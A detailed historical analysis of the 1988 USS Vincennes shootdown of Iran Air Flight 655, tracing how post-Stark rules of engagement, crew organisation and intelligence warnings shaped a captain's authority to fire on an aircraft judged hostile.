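# The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655: authority to fire in self-defence under time pressure

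## The shootdown in outline and the terms needed to follow it

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American guided-missile cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The aircraft, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai, had been in the air for seven minutes. It was climbing inside its assigned airway and transmitting a civil identification code. The cruiser was in a gunfight with Iranian boats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14, an American-built fighter, descending to attack. The captain, Will Rogers, fired two missiles. The American military's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found no negligent or culpable conduct by any naval personnel (Fogarty 1988, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air*).

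Rogers's standing orders let him fire once he judged that an attack was imminent, without waiting for the aircraft to shoot first or for an order from above. He told his superior what he meant to do and the superior agreed, but those aboard the ship judged what the aircraft was and what it was about to do. The shootdown therefore raises the question of what follows when an agent may use force on its own reading of another's intent, which is broader than the question of who misread which display.

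Accounts of the day differ by half an hour because they use different local times. Fogarty gives all times in "Z", the military label for Greenwich time, which was three and a half hours behind Iranian time. Flight 655 took off at 0647Z, or 10:17 a.m. in Iran, 27 minutes late. The Los Angeles Times, in *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, put the take-off at 9:47, which is the same moment on a clock three hours ahead of Z.

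### The war at sea

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980. Merchant ships became regular targets in 1984, after Iraq had bought Exocet anti-ship missiles from France and begun to strike shipping to cut Iran's oil revenue. Iran answered by attacking tankers, to keep war supplies from reaching Iraq. Fogarty counts 187 attacks by Iranian aircraft and warships from March 1984 onwards, most of them before August 1986. After that Iran rarely risked its fighters against ships. By late 1987 the usual attackers were small boats run by the Iranian Revolutionary Guard, a force separate from the regular navy. The boats were armed with rocket launchers, rocket-propelled grenades and small arms.

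The United States came into this "tanker war" in 1987, when its navy began escorting Kuwaiti tankers that had taken the American flag. Iran saw the escorts as a provocation because they hindered its retaliation for Iraqi raids. It laid mines, which badly damaged the tanker Bridgeton in July 1987 and the American frigate Samuel B. Roberts in April 1988. It also built launch sites around the Strait of Hormuz for the Silkworm, a heavy anti-ship missile that could be fired from land at a few minutes' notice. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of Fogarty's report that the Silkworm was the reason for having a ship like the Vincennes there, since it was the navy's best defence against such a missile. On the morning of 3 July, however, the Vincennes was fighting speedboats.

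Civil aircraft kept flying over all of this. Eighteen commercial air routes crossed the Persian Gulf and covered at least half of its navigable waters. In the week ending 13 July, after the shootdown, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the airspace of one control centre in Oman. Flight 655's route, an airway called Amber 59, was 20 miles wide where it left the Iranian coast and ran over the strait to the Emirates.

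Bandar Abbas was the only working airfield in the southern Gulf area that Iran's airlines and air force shared. Ten airline departures were scheduled for 3 July. The Americans estimated that the military aircraft there that day were at least one F-14, about six serviceable F-4 fighter-bombers and a C-130 transport. The crew of an American ship therefore could not tell whether an aircraft was civilian or military from the fact that it had left Bandar Abbas.

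### The combat information centre

The crew of a modern warship run its sensors and weapons from a darkened room called the combat information centre. Rogers was there throughout the engagement. The released text of Fogarty's report blacks out most of the crew's names but leaves their positions, six of which matter for what happened to Flight 655.

| Position | Task on 3 July 1988 |
|---|---|
| Captain | Commanded the ship and turned the key that allowed the missiles to fire |
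| Tactical action officer | Directed the fight against the boats, including the guns and the ship's course and speed; the only other person aboard with authority to release weapons |
| Air-warfare adviser ("Golf Whiskey") | Sat at the captain's left, summed up the air picture for him and reported by radio to the task force commander |
| Air-warfare coordinator | Ran the ship's own air-defence consoles, ordered radio warnings to aircraft and worked through the console steps that prepare a missile |
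| Tactical information coordinator | A petty officer who announced the aircraft's range and altitude on the internal voice circuit |
| Identification supervisor | A petty officer who interrogated aircraft transponders and classified contacts |

Information about aircraft was meant to pass from the two petty officers to the air-warfare coordinator, then to the adviser, and then to the captain. The first of two disruptions to this chain was a change Rogers had made for the Gulf. "Golf Whiskey" was the radio call sign of the officer responsible for air defence across the whole American force there. The task force commander had given that duty to Rogers, who assigned a highly trusted officer with five years aboard to the seat to carry it out. Fogarty concluded that this took coordination of the ship's own air defence away from the air-warfare coordinator and left him acting largely as a console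 operator. The adviser had to handle the radio as well as the air picture, so he had less attention for checking what he heard.

The other was the voice circuit, which the ship's doctrine reserved for a short list of senior positions and a few others, including the tactical information coordinator. On 3 July the identification supervisor and various other operators were also on it, so a petty officer's announcement could reach the adviser and the captain at the same time as everyone else, before anyone had confirmed it.

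Rogers also practised what the navy calls command by negation, in which subordinates act on their own initiative and report what they are doing, and the commander speaks up only to overrule them. This is a sensible way to fight several threats at once. But it also makes the commander rely heavily on the accuracy of what people tell him, as General George Crist, head of the American command for the Middle East, observed in his endorsement of Fogarty's findings.

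The Vincennes was under the command of Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who led the Joint Task Force Middle East from a flagship in port at Bahrain. The ship reported an approaching F-14, announced that it would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away, and asked for his concurrence, meaning a superior's agreement to an action that a subordinate has already proposed. Less concurred and told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data feed from the cruiser and no time to verify its report, so his agreement was not an independent check on the ship's judgement.

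### Aegis, transponder codes and track numbers

The navy built the Vincennes around Aegis, a system that combines a long-range radar, computers and missile launchers. Aegis detects aircraft, tracks many of them at once and calculates the range, bearing, course, speed and altitude of each. It does not identify aircraft types. The cruiser's radar operators could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one, whatever its angle to the radar. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types and that identifying them was "still a matter for human judgment".

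The operators read the figures for a chosen aircraft off a small text display on their consoles. Four large screens, each 42 inches square, showed the captain and his senior officers a map with symbols and short labels, but could not show altitude in real time. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to watch its altitude on a console or listen to a person who was watching it.

Aegis also recorded on magnetic tape each contact's track second by second, its transponder codes and the buttons that most operators pressed. The button presses of the captain, the tactical action officer and the adviser are missing because analysts could not extract data from the part of the system that included their consoles. The tapes are why so much is known about those seven minutes. They are awkward for the crew because they show that the computers tracked a steadily climbing aircraft with a civil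 code from beginning to end. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on that data alone.

The code comes from IFF, short for "identification, friend or foe". A ship sends a radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft automatically answers with a number. Aircrews call this "squawking". The answers come in several modes. Mode II is military, while both civil and military aircraft use Mode III. An airliner's reply can include its altitude reading, which gave the Vincennes a second measurement to compare with the radar's. Flight 655 answered in Mode III with the code 6760 from take-off until the missiles struck. The manufacturer had never delivered an Airbus with Mode II equipment.

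A Mode II reply is good evidence that an aircraft is military, if the reply really came from that aircraft, but a Mode III reply does not show that it is civilian. Fighters can send Mode III too, and American ships had seen Iranian military aircraft use every mode and sometimes follow commercial routes. Fogarty treated only Mode IV as decisive, but American forces use that mode to recognise their own side, so it could not help distinguish an Iranian airliner from an Iranian fighter.

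Ships that work together share radar data over a link, where each contact has a four-digit track number so that every ship can refer to it. If two ships detect the same aircraft separately, they can give it two numbers. This happened within about a minute of Flight 655's take-off, when the Vincennes reported it as 4474 and the frigate USS Sides, some 18 miles away, reported it as 4131. The Vincennes's computers recognised the duplicate, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS Manchester used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than a hundred miles away over the Gulf of Oman. An operator who called up 4474 during the engagement, expecting Flight 655, would have read the other aircraft's altitude and speed.

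American ships warned aircraft by radio on two emergency frequencies, 243.0 megahertz for military aircraft and 121.5 for all aircraft. Airliners could hear only 121.5. Each ship in the Gulf had one radio for the civil aviation band, which it kept on that frequency. Changing the radio's pre-set frequency could take an hour or more, so a captain had no practical way to listen to an airliner's conversation with air traffic control. If a pilot did not answer a warning, the captain could not know whether the pilot was ignoring it, had not heard it, or thought it was meant for someone else.

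### Hostile act and hostile intent

Rules of engagement are standing orders that say when, and against whom, a force may use weapons. The rules in force in the Gulf recognised two grounds for firing in self-defence, hostile act and hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force that has already begun. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent attack, which the commander must infer from behaviour. A ship normally had to identify an aircraft positively before declaring it hostile and engaging it, but either ground lifted that requirement, so a captain who had inferred hostile intent could fire without being sure what the aircraft was.

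The boats' actions on the morning of 3 July include an example of each. At 0615Z the crew of the Vincennes's helicopter reported that a group of boats had fired on it, after seeing several small flashes and puffs of smoke about a hundred yards away. Firing on the helicopter is a hostile act. Whether it happened is a question of fact that witnesses can observe directly, although they can be mistaken.

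Later, as the cruiser and the frigate Elmer Montgomery closed in at high speed, two of the boats turned towards them. The American commanders took the turn as a sign of hostile intent, and the ships opened fire at 0643Z. Boats may turn towards a warship to attack it, to get a better look, or because two large ships are bearing down on them and they have to manoeuvre. The frigate's captain remembered two of them manoeuvring erratically and appearing to close, which fits more than one of these explanations. Since the commanders could see only the boats' movements, they had to use what they knew of Iranian boats to judge whether an attack was coming.

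With the boats, at least, Rogers had a basis for inferring intent from the turn, because he was satisfied that this group had already shot at his helicopter.

The aircraft had committed no hostile act. The ship's crew inferred a threat because it had left Bandar Abbas, was flying towards the ship and gaining speed, and did not answer the radio. These observations were correct, but they fitted equally well with an airliner climbing towards Dubai whose crew had not heard the calls or had not realised they were the ones being called. The two reports that pointed most strongly to a fighter, that the aircraft was sending a military transponder code and that it was losing height, were both wrong about this aircraft.

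## How captains were given authority to fire first, 1987 to 1988

Less than fourteen months before the Vincennes shot down an airliner, the crew of another American warship in the Gulf failed to fire at a real attacker, and 37 of them died. The navy punished that ship's captain. American commanders then revised the rules of engagement for the Gulf, and Rogers sailed under the new rules.

### The attack on the USS Stark

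On the evening of 17 May 1987, the frigate USS Stark was patrolling international waters in the central Gulf when an Iraqi pilot hit it with two Exocet missiles. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the inquiry. His report, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with the opinions blacked out, gives the sequence of events almost minute by minute.

An American radar plane was tracking the aircraft, which the navy identified as an F-1 Mirage fighter, and the destroyer USS Coontz relayed the fighter's position every few minutes. At 8:15 p.m. the Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, visited the combat information centre and told his tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, to watch the aircraft closely because recent Iraqi flights had been going further south. At 8:55, from the bridge, Brindel asked why the ship's own radar was not showing the aircraft. He then went to his cabin, and nobody told him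 when the radar picked up the fighter.

At 9:03, with the aircraft 43 nautical miles away, an operator asked Moncrief for permission to send the standard radio warning. Moncrief answered, "No, wait." Two minutes later the pilot turned towards the ship from 32.5 miles, and nobody in the room noticed. Moncrief saw the change of course at 9:07, the same minute the pilot fired his first missile. He sent for Brindel and ordered two radio warnings. The pilot fired again at 9:08. The first missile struck at 9:09, and the second 20 to 30 seconds later.

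The crew never fired a weapon or used a countermeasure. The ship's Phalanx, an automatic gun for shooting down missiles at close range, stayed on standby. The technician who operated it had gone to the toilet, and nobody was at the weapons control officer's console when the attack run began. The second-in-command had been in the room for about five minutes, waiting to discuss administrative matters, and had not asked what was going on. Brindel believed the ship was at a higher state of readiness than his watch officers did.

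The Iraqi pilot had also misjudged the Stark's position. According to a Pentagon account in the Los Angeles Times (1987), he was sure that his target was inside the zone that Iran had closed to foreign ships, where Iraq treated any vessel as hostile. The Pentagon placed the Stark 10 to 15 nautical miles outside that zone, while Sharp placed it 20 miles outside.

Three days earlier another Iraqi Mirage had approached the Coontz. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association for naval officers, her crew radioed the pilot to identify himself when he came within 39 miles. While they waited for an answer, they turned the ship broadside to bring her weapons to bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff, metal strips scattered to confuse a missile's radar. The pilot never turned towards them. The Coontz's captain had no more authority to fire than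 Brindel, and his crew did not fire.

Sharp concluded that the existing rules were "sufficient to enable Stark to defend herself" without taking the first hit, as quoted in the Naval Institute article. He also judged the ship's equipment good enough if the crew had used it properly, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. Brindel disagreed. In a letter to two weekly newspapers, covered in the Los Angeles Times article *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, he admitted "deficiencies in the watch" but wrote that the radars and electronics "did not function as advertised". He may have been partly right, since it remains unclear whether the ship's sensors detected the missiles. But faulty sensors do not explain why Moncrief held back the warning, or why nobody noticed the aircraft turn while the radar was tracking it.

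Before the attack, Brindel had been on the navy's fast track for promotion, according to a profile in the Los Angeles Times (1987). Sharp recommended a court-martial (*Stark Skipper May Be Court-Martialed*, Los Angeles Times), and the navy charged Brindel and Moncrief with dereliction of duty. Admiral Frank Kelso, commander of the Atlantic Fleet, chose to reprimand them instead. His reasons, according to *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* in the same newspaper, were that the attack had come from a source nobody expected to be hostile, that both men had shown heroism in saving the ship, and that a long trial would add to the families' grief. Brindel retired one rank lower, which reduced his pension by about $100,000 over his expected lifetime. Moncrief resigned after about eight years' service, without a pension.

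### What the navy changed

The Naval Institute article suggests what needed revising if Brindel already had the authority to defend his ship: "Authority, however, does not equal expectation." Before May 1987, American commanders in the Gulf worried mainly about mines and political incidents. Iraq was close to being an ally, and its aircraft flew over American ships every day. Captains had to avoid shooting one down on a guess about its intent. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1987) defended Brindel on similar grounds, arguing that he had sailed under strict rules meant to keep the navy out of diplomatic trouble.

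That expectation persisted at first. Within days of the attack, Admiral Harold Bernsen, who commanded the American ships in the Gulf, said that the rules had not changed. "We are not out here to shoot down aircraft indiscriminately," he told reporters, according to The Press, in *U.S. Navy begins inquiry into Stark incident* (1987). By 12 June, when Sharp signed his report, commanders had revised the rules. Admiral Crowe later wrote in his endorsement of Fogarty's report that the revisions were meant to clarify that captains could take protective measures once an aircraft or ship showed hostile intent. Captains learned that they "do not have to be shot at before responding", and that they had an unambiguous responsibility to protect their ships and people.

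Much of the wording of Rogers's rules was nevertheless older than the attack on the Stark. "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack" appears in both Sharp's list of the rules for the Stark and Fogarty's list for the Vincennes. The guidance on suicide attackers dates from September 1986. A captain reading these rules in 1988 knew what had happened to Brindel, and his superiors had told him that they expected him to act on the rules.

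### The rules clause by clause

Fogarty quotes the rules from a message that General Crist's command sent on 23 May 1988, from an older operation order for American ships in the Gulf, and from local directives on how to label aircraft. Censors blacked out several of the paragraphs on aircraft, but enough remains to follow the reasoning required of a captain.

A captain's primary responsibility was to defend his ship against attack or the threat of imminent attack. The commander on the scene, the task force commander and Crist could each declare a foreign force hostile if the situation required immediate defensive action and there was no time to communicate with superiors. This is pre-delegated authority, meaning permission given in advance to act on one's own judgement when stated conditions are met. The commander on the scene also judged whether those conditions were met.

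Other clauses required American ships to keep a set distance from Iranian and Iraqi craft to avoid looking provocative. They could not enter Iranian waters or airspace unless pursuing an attacker who still posed an imminent threat, and they had to break off once the threat was no longer immediate.

For aircraft, the rules made hostile intent and hostile act the "sole exception" to the requirement of positive identification.

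A captain was supposed to warn an aircraft before firing on it. The radio warnings had a fixed form, and Sharp gives the version in use at the time of the Stark attack. In the first call, the ship identified the aircraft by its course, speed and altitude, told the pilot that he was approaching an American warship, and asked who he was and what he intended. If he did not reply and kept coming, the ship warned him in a second call that he was standing into danger and might be subject to "United States defensive measures". The second call also applied if a pilot gave his identity and a harmless purpose but then manoeuvred in a threatening way.

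If the radio produced no reply, the operation order told the captain not to stop after one step but to "do something to attract attention". Fogarty reproduces the list of further steps:

1. Lock the fire-control radar, which guides the ship's weapons, onto the contact.
2. Turn the ship so that her weapons have a clear line of fire.
3. Shoot flares.
4. Flash signal lamps or searchlights.
5. Point the guns.
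6. Fire warning shots, timed to burst away from the contact.

These steps suit a boat or a fighter much better than an airliner. A fighter pilot may have a receiver that alerts him when a radar locks on. Airliners do not normally carry one, and Fogarty noted that ships should expect no reaction from them to a lock-on. The other signals work only if the pilot sees them. On 3 July 1988 the estimated visibility was eight to ten miles, while Iranian aircraft could launch the Maverick, a television-guided missile, from up to 13 miles away. A captain who relied on lights and flares would therefore have let a possible attacker come within missile range before its pilot could see them, which left radio as the only way to warn an airliner in time.

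The list ends by stating that the self-defence paragraph applies if the captain is confident that the contact has received the warning and it still keeps closing. Read strictly, this condition would have restrained a captain facing an aircraft that did not reply, because silence is poor evidence that anyone has heard a warning. But the self-defence paragraph does not repeat the condition. It requires only that a potentially hostile contact "persists in closing after you warn him away" and that the captain judges an attack to be imminent. He then has "an inherent right and responsibility" to act. The next sentence is the one about not absorbing a first attack.

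### Why innocent behaviour could not clear an aircraft

The identification rule protected airliners less than it appears to when read alone, because the exception for hostile intent covered every case in which a captain would want to fire in self-defence. A captain firing in self-defence believes that the aircraft is about to attack, and therefore that it has shown hostile intent. In such cases, identification mattered only as evidence of intent.

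The local directives also set the captain's starting assumption, because they required every radar contact that originated in Iran to be entered in the system as "unknown assumed enemy". The ship's computers could apply an "assumed enemy" label automatically, but on the Vincennes they were set to do so only for unknown contacts above 55,000 feet flying at 1,150 knots or more. A slow aircraft climbing out of Bandar Abbas got the label from this standing order. The label did not authorise anyone to fire, because declaring an aircraft hostile was a separate step. The two were easy to confuse, and Crowe's endorsement described the contact as "unidentified assumed hostile". After the shootdown, Crist ordered the guidance corrected.

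The September 1986 guidance then made normal behaviour weaker evidence for removing the label. It described the most serious threat as a terrorist or suicide attack, most likely by a military cargo or surveillance aircraft, or by a non-military boat or aircraft, that would appear to be "operating in a 'normal' manner up to the point of attack". It rated an open attack by Iranian or Iraqi combat aircraft as a lesser but still serious danger.

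Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows what this does to a captain's reasoning:

odds of attack after an observation = odds before it × (chance that an attacker would behave this way ÷ chance that a harmless aircraft would)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a captain starts with odds of 1 to 10 that the pilot of an approaching aircraft means to attack, and that harmless aircraft always fly normally. If only one attacker in twenty would fly normally, seeing normal flight lowers the odds to 1 to 200. If nine in ten would, it lowers them only to about 1 to 11. The suicide guidance pushed captains towards the second assumption, which made steady flight along an airway weak evidence that an aircraft was harmless. The labelling order encouraged them to start from higher odds than the heavy airline traffic justified.

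Crowe reasoned about Flight 655 in the same way. He gave little weight to its position inside an airway, because an attacker would probably prefer to be in one if that confused his target. He also gave little weight to the transponder codes, because an attacker might send a civil code or none. He wrote that the captain was obliged to treat the contact just as he would an F-14 as long as it remained a possible "hostile".

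The directives offered some protection by including a criterion for classifying an aircraft as commercial. Censors blacked out most of this criterion, which Crist raised in the same paragraph where he ordered the label corrected. A pilot could also protect himself by answering the radio or turning away, if he realised that the ship was calling him.

The rules allowed captains to fire first but did not require it. A captain still had to judge that an attack was imminent, and the version Sharp quotes allowed only necessary and proportional force. Under these provisions, though, nothing about an aircraft's ordinary flight obliged him to hold fire any longer.

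### What the airlines were told

On 8 September 1987 the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued an updated notice to airmen, the standard warning to pilots about hazards, for the Persian Gulf, the Strait of Hormuz, the Gulf of Oman and the northern Arabian Sea. Crews flying there were to monitor one of the two emergency frequencies and be ready to identify themselves and state their intentions. A crew that did not respond, or that flew in a threatening manner, could be at risk from American defensive measures. The State Department and the International Civil Aviation Organization both told Fogarty that the notice had reached the Iranian government.

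Crowe wrote that airlines had accepted the practice "despite some grumbling", although few had changed their routes. The notice made an unanswered call look more suspicious to captains, because any pilot who had read it would know to reply. But obeying a warning could also be dangerous. On 8 June 1988 the USS Halyburton issued almost continuous challenges to an aircraft landing at Dubai. The crew of British Airways Flight 147 acknowledged, turned as the ship directed, and nearly collided with another airliner. Dubai's air traffic controllers protested formally, and the American embassy sent a letter of apology.

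Between 2 June and 2 July 1988, the task force's ships issued 150 challenges, of which 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners. Crews were therefore used to challenging military aircraft rather than airliners.

### Who could fire on the Vincennes

Captain Rogers decided who aboard the Vincennes could use the authority to fire that had been delegated to the ship in advance. His standing orders of 9 January 1988 limited it to himself and the tactical action officer, and expressly withheld it from the officers who stood the "Golf Whiskey" watch. Three exercises between 6 and 20 May tested how the crew interpreted the Gulf rules of engagement and whether they responded correctly.

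Only two senior people could decide to fire, which guarded against a nervous operator firing on impulse. It also meant that the people with the right to fire did not have close knowledge of the aircraft. On 3 July both were fighting the boats, and the adviser who assessed the air threat could only make recommendations. The restriction did not add a second check on the information behind the decision.

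Wider authority also does not ensure that someone will use it. The Stark's second-in-command had written authority to direct the tactical action officer in an emergency, and even to relieve him. He was in the room when the aircraft turned, but he did not direct or relieve the officer.

### The case for letting captains fire first

The timing of the Stark attack is the strongest argument for giving a captain this authority. The pilot turned towards the ship four minutes before the first missile hit and fired two minutes after turning. A captain who waited for a hostile act would have had two minutes to recognise it and respond, and only if someone saw the launch. The Stark's forward lookout did see it, but at first mistook the light on the horizon for another vessel. According to the Naval Institute article, the ship's main missile could be used against the aircraft but not against an Exocet.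 It could therefore have prevented the attack only if the crew had fired it before the pilot fired.

Rogers also had little time to decide. Crowe put the closing speed of Flight 655 at five to six miles a minute, and judged that Rogers had to act before it came much nearer than ten miles. Inside that distance, he would have had less room to fire again if he missed, and a fighter could already have launched a Maverick. An aircraft at that speed goes from 20 miles away to 10 in about two minutes. The Silkworm missiles on the Iranian coast allowed even less time, because their flight was measured in seconds. In either case, a superior in Bahrain would not have had time to examine an unclear radar contact.

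The United States also had reason not to tie the authority to a list of enemies. Iraq would not have been on such a list in May 1987, and the men on the Stark died partly because their officers trusted an aircraft because it was Iraqi. A rule based on behaviour covers attacks made by mistake or by a supposed friend. It may also deter attacks, since an opponent who knows that a ship will always wait can choose his moment. After the Stark attack, The Press reported that Iranian officials called the American navy a "paper tiger". The underlying reason for the authority was the captain's duty to the several hundred people aboard, who could not leave the ship and depended on his judgement.

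The Stark's crew neglected many measures that would have harmed nobody, so this is not a complete case for shooting early.

The crew of the Coontz took those measures when they made an early radio call, turned to bring weapons to bear and armed their chaff. Moncrief could also have locked on the fire-control radar and switched the Phalanx to automatic. These preparations can be reversed, unlike firing a missile at an aircraft. They might still have failed, since the Exocets came in near the edge of the Phalanx's field of fire. The attack on the Stark is therefore strong evidence for readiness and early warning, but weaker evidence for firing on an unidentified aircraft.

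### The price of each mistake

A captain entering the Gulf in the spring of 1988 had a recent example of what happened to an officer who did not defend his ship. Thirty-seven of Brindel's men had died, and he had lost his command, a rank and part of his pension and come close to a court-martial. There was no comparable example of a captain firing wrongly until the Vincennes. In that case, Fogarty found no culpable conduct in the deaths of 290 people. Crist issued a single administrative censure, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci directed in his covering memorandum that it be withdrawn.

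The two outcomes do not prove that the navy punished hesitation and excused error. Kelso reprimanded Brindel and Moncrief because their ship was not ready, with consoles empty and weapons on standby, whereas Rogers's crew were at battle stations and he acted on what they told him. Rogers also could not have known in advance how his superiors would judge him. But the rules, like the penalties, favoured a captain who fired over one who hesitated. They made defending the ship both a right and a responsibility. The clauses Fogarty quotes required the captain to warn and identify an aircraft that might be innocent, but he no longer had to identify it once he himself judged its intent hostile.

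## What the crew expected to meet, April to 2 July 1988

Under the rules, Rogers had to infer an aircraft's intent from its behaviour, and his judgement depended a good deal on what he and his crew already expected to fly out of Bandar Abbas. The Vincennes had never been in combat, and its crew formed their expectations from a battle they had missed, exercises on the way to the Gulf, and the intelligence messages that reached the ship in June.

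### The fighting of 18 April

On 18 April 1988, four days after a mine damaged the Samuel B. Roberts, American forces attacked two Iranian offshore oil facilities, Sirri and Sassan, in a retaliatory operation called Praying Mantis. Iran sent warships and aircraft from Bandar Abbas, and Revolutionary Guard boats from two islands, against oil rigs and platforms with American owners or connections. According to Fogarty, the Americans sank or severely damaged two Iranian frigates and a missile boat that day.

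Eleven F-4s took off from Bandar Abbas during the fighting. The pilot of one did not answer repeated warnings and kept approaching the cruiser USS Wainwright, whose crew damaged the plane with missiles. Crowe later pointed out that the F-4s threatening American ships had sent no transponder codes.

Captains who came to the Gulf after the battle of 18 April could conclude that Iranian fighters might join a fight between ships, and that an aircraft approaching in silence might well be one of them. Most of that battle had taken place in the waters where the Vincennes would meet the boats on 3 July, and Rogers told the inquiry that he had this precedent in mind. It was a weak precedent for a skirmish with speedboats, because on 18 April Iran was responding to a planned attack on its oil platforms and had frigates at sea. Iranian aircraft had made their last confirmed attack on a merchant ship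 on 2 February, when two F-4s fired Maverick missiles at the Liberian tanker Petrobulk Pilot, about 30 nautical miles from where the Vincennes would fire.

At the end of April, Carlucci extended American protection to friendly and neutral ships outside the war-exclusion zone, according to *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992). Dotterway, an air force captain, interviewed Rogers for this Naval Postgraduate School thesis. The extended protection gave American captains more reason to step in when Iranian boats threatened a merchant ship, which made a gunfight within reach of Bandar Abbas more likely.

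### Refitted fighters, suicide pilots and a holiday weekend

Iranian fighters had usually patrolled one at a time, but in June they began to fly in pairs, making 25 two-plane patrols between 2 and 15 June. On 18 June the task force staff told ships to be alert for "more aggressive behavior". They also passed on reports that Iran planned to refit some F-4s to attack surface targets with bombs, Maverick missiles or an unguided weapon called Eagle. Two days later they added that Iran was adapting air-defence weapons for use against ships.

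On 25 June Iran moved at least one F-14, and possibly two or three, from their home field at Bushehr to Bandar Abbas. The staff's message the next day described the move as an increased threat to "allied aircraft". That wording was reasonable because the F-14 was designed to shoot down other aircraft, and Fogarty found no record of Iran using one to bomb anything. On joining the force, the Vincennes had received an estimate that a converted F-14 would have to come within two nautical miles of a ship to bomb it. Censors blacked out that distance in one copy of the report released by the U.S. Department of Defense but left it in another.

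On that estimate, an F-14 ten miles away was still far out of bombing range of the ship. The reports of refitted aircraft made that distance less reassuring, because a fighter carrying Mavericks could attack from up to 13 miles. The crew therefore had to treat the F-14 as capable of destroying a ship, although nobody had seen one attack a ship.

In April, naval intelligence had also reported that the Revolutionary Guard was training pilots for suicide missions, which made the older guidance on suicide attacks seem more urgent. A pilot who meant to crash into the ship needed no special weapon, so knowing what weapons an aircraft could carry was now much less reassuring.

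The last warnings came at the turn of the month. Iraq had won ground battles and stepped up its air attacks on Iranian tankers, and the task force staff expected Iran to retaliate. They warned ships to "anticipate IRGC ship attacks", meaning Revolutionary Guard attacks on merchant ships. There was a separate warning of an unusual attack on Americans over the 4 July weekend. Both Rogers and his air-warfare adviser later gave the holiday warning as one reason they believed the aircraft was hostile. But Crowe wrote that Muslim and American holidays "inevitably" produced reports of this kind. If so, this one was little evidence that an attack was likely that weekend.

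Part of the staff's forecast came true on the evening of 2 July, when Revolutionary Guard boats attacked the Danish ship Karama Maersk. The crew of the Elmer Montgomery saw them fire three rockets before a warning shot drove them off. On the same day, the crew of another American ship, USS Halsey, warned away an F-14 that had come close enough for them to consider it potentially threatening.

In June the crew were reading messages about a growing threat, but Iran attacked fewer ships that month than in any earlier month of the year. Monthly counts reproduced by Dotterway show 13 ships attacked by Iran in March, seven in April, five in May and three in June. The fall does not prove that the warnings were wrong, since Iran may have been preparing something or recovering from its losses in April.

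### Practice against attackers

On 20 April, two days after the battle, the navy ordered the Vincennes to leave a fleet exercise and prepare for the Gulf. It sailed on 25 April. Preparation for such a deployment usually included two exercises devoted to the Middle East, one off California and one off Hawaii, but the ship missed both.

In February the crew had spent four days on a simulated escort mission, practising against Silkworm missiles, terrorist aircraft, small boats and swimmers. The part of the April exercise they completed covered air strikes, fast patrol boats and the rules of engagement. The ship held the navy's top readiness ratings when it left, although Dotterway notes that these came from a self-assessment.

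At Subic Bay in the Philippines, from 9 to 12 May, the crew fired two missiles successfully, practised gunnery and drilled against boats by day and night. Seventeen American air force and marine aircraft also staged a mock attack on the ship. Dotterway says the crew effectively picked out the attackers from other aircraft, including ordinary traffic near an American air base. According to Fogarty, however, they told friend from attacker mainly by Mode IV signals. Neither an Iranian fighter nor an Iranian airliner would send these, so the exercise was less useful as preparation for the Gulf.

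Fogarty describes no drill, in the three exercises on the rules of engagement or elsewhere, in which an airliner took off from a hostile coast and flew towards the ship. Such a drill would have given the crew practice in deciding under pressure that an approaching aircraft was harmless.

In its introductory briefing, the task force described civil air traffic as "very complex but ordered" and told crews to be concerned about aircraft that departed from the normal pattern, but it did not cover particular routes or timetables. It also warned that on the military emergency frequency "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft", so crews could not use silence on that frequency to tell the two apart. The staff first sent ships an airline timetable on 28 June, five days before the shootdown. It listed Flight 655 for 9:50 a.m. on Tuesdays and Sundays, and 3 July was a Sunday.

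Rogers and his senior watch officers regularly checked the timetable in the combat information centre, and he had discussed the crowded airspace with Less several times. They knew that airliners were a problem, but had few good ways of recognising one. Intelligence had given them a signature for the F-14, the Mode II code 1100, but there was no equivalent for airliners. Ships shared informal notes of airline codes, but operators had seen airliners change codes as they crossed the Gulf.

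Speed was also of limited use in telling an F-14 from an airliner. Iranian F-14s climbed to their patrol stations at about 250 knots and patrolled at 350 to 400, while an Airbus normally climbed at 350 to 370. An aircraft climbing at 350 knots resembled an airliner more than an F-14, but only an operator who knew these figures and was sure the aircraft was climbing could recognise this.

How the crew applied the instruction to watch for departures from the normal pattern depended on what they thought was normal. Rogers believed that airliners kept very close to the centre of their airways, and the ones his crew had watched usually flew higher than Flight 655 did. Most traffic over the Gulf was passing through at cruising height, so this impression was probably based on few flights that had just left Bandar Abbas. The crew had some chance to observe those flights too, because the Vincennes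 patrolled near the strait on 1 to 8 June and 12 to 16 June. If the timetable was already in force, Flight 655 was due on four of those days, two Sundays and two Tuesdays, but nobody had yet sent the crew a schedule that would have identified it.

### Moving the best air-defence officer

Rogers reorganised the watch before the ship reached Subic Bay. Dotterway explains that the navy had no aircraft carrier assigned inside the Gulf, and the Vincennes was to coordinate air defence for the force there. Rogers met his second-in-command, combat systems officer and operations officer, and decided that the last two would share the "Golf Whiskey" watch.

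The air-warfare coordinator normally supervised the operators tracking aircraft and reported to the tactical action officer, who was responsible to the captain for every kind of threat. The crew had been told to expect boats and aircraft to attack together, which would have left one person managing both fights. Rogers divided the work so that the tactical action officer kept the fight against boats and a second officer with the same qualification took charge of air threats.

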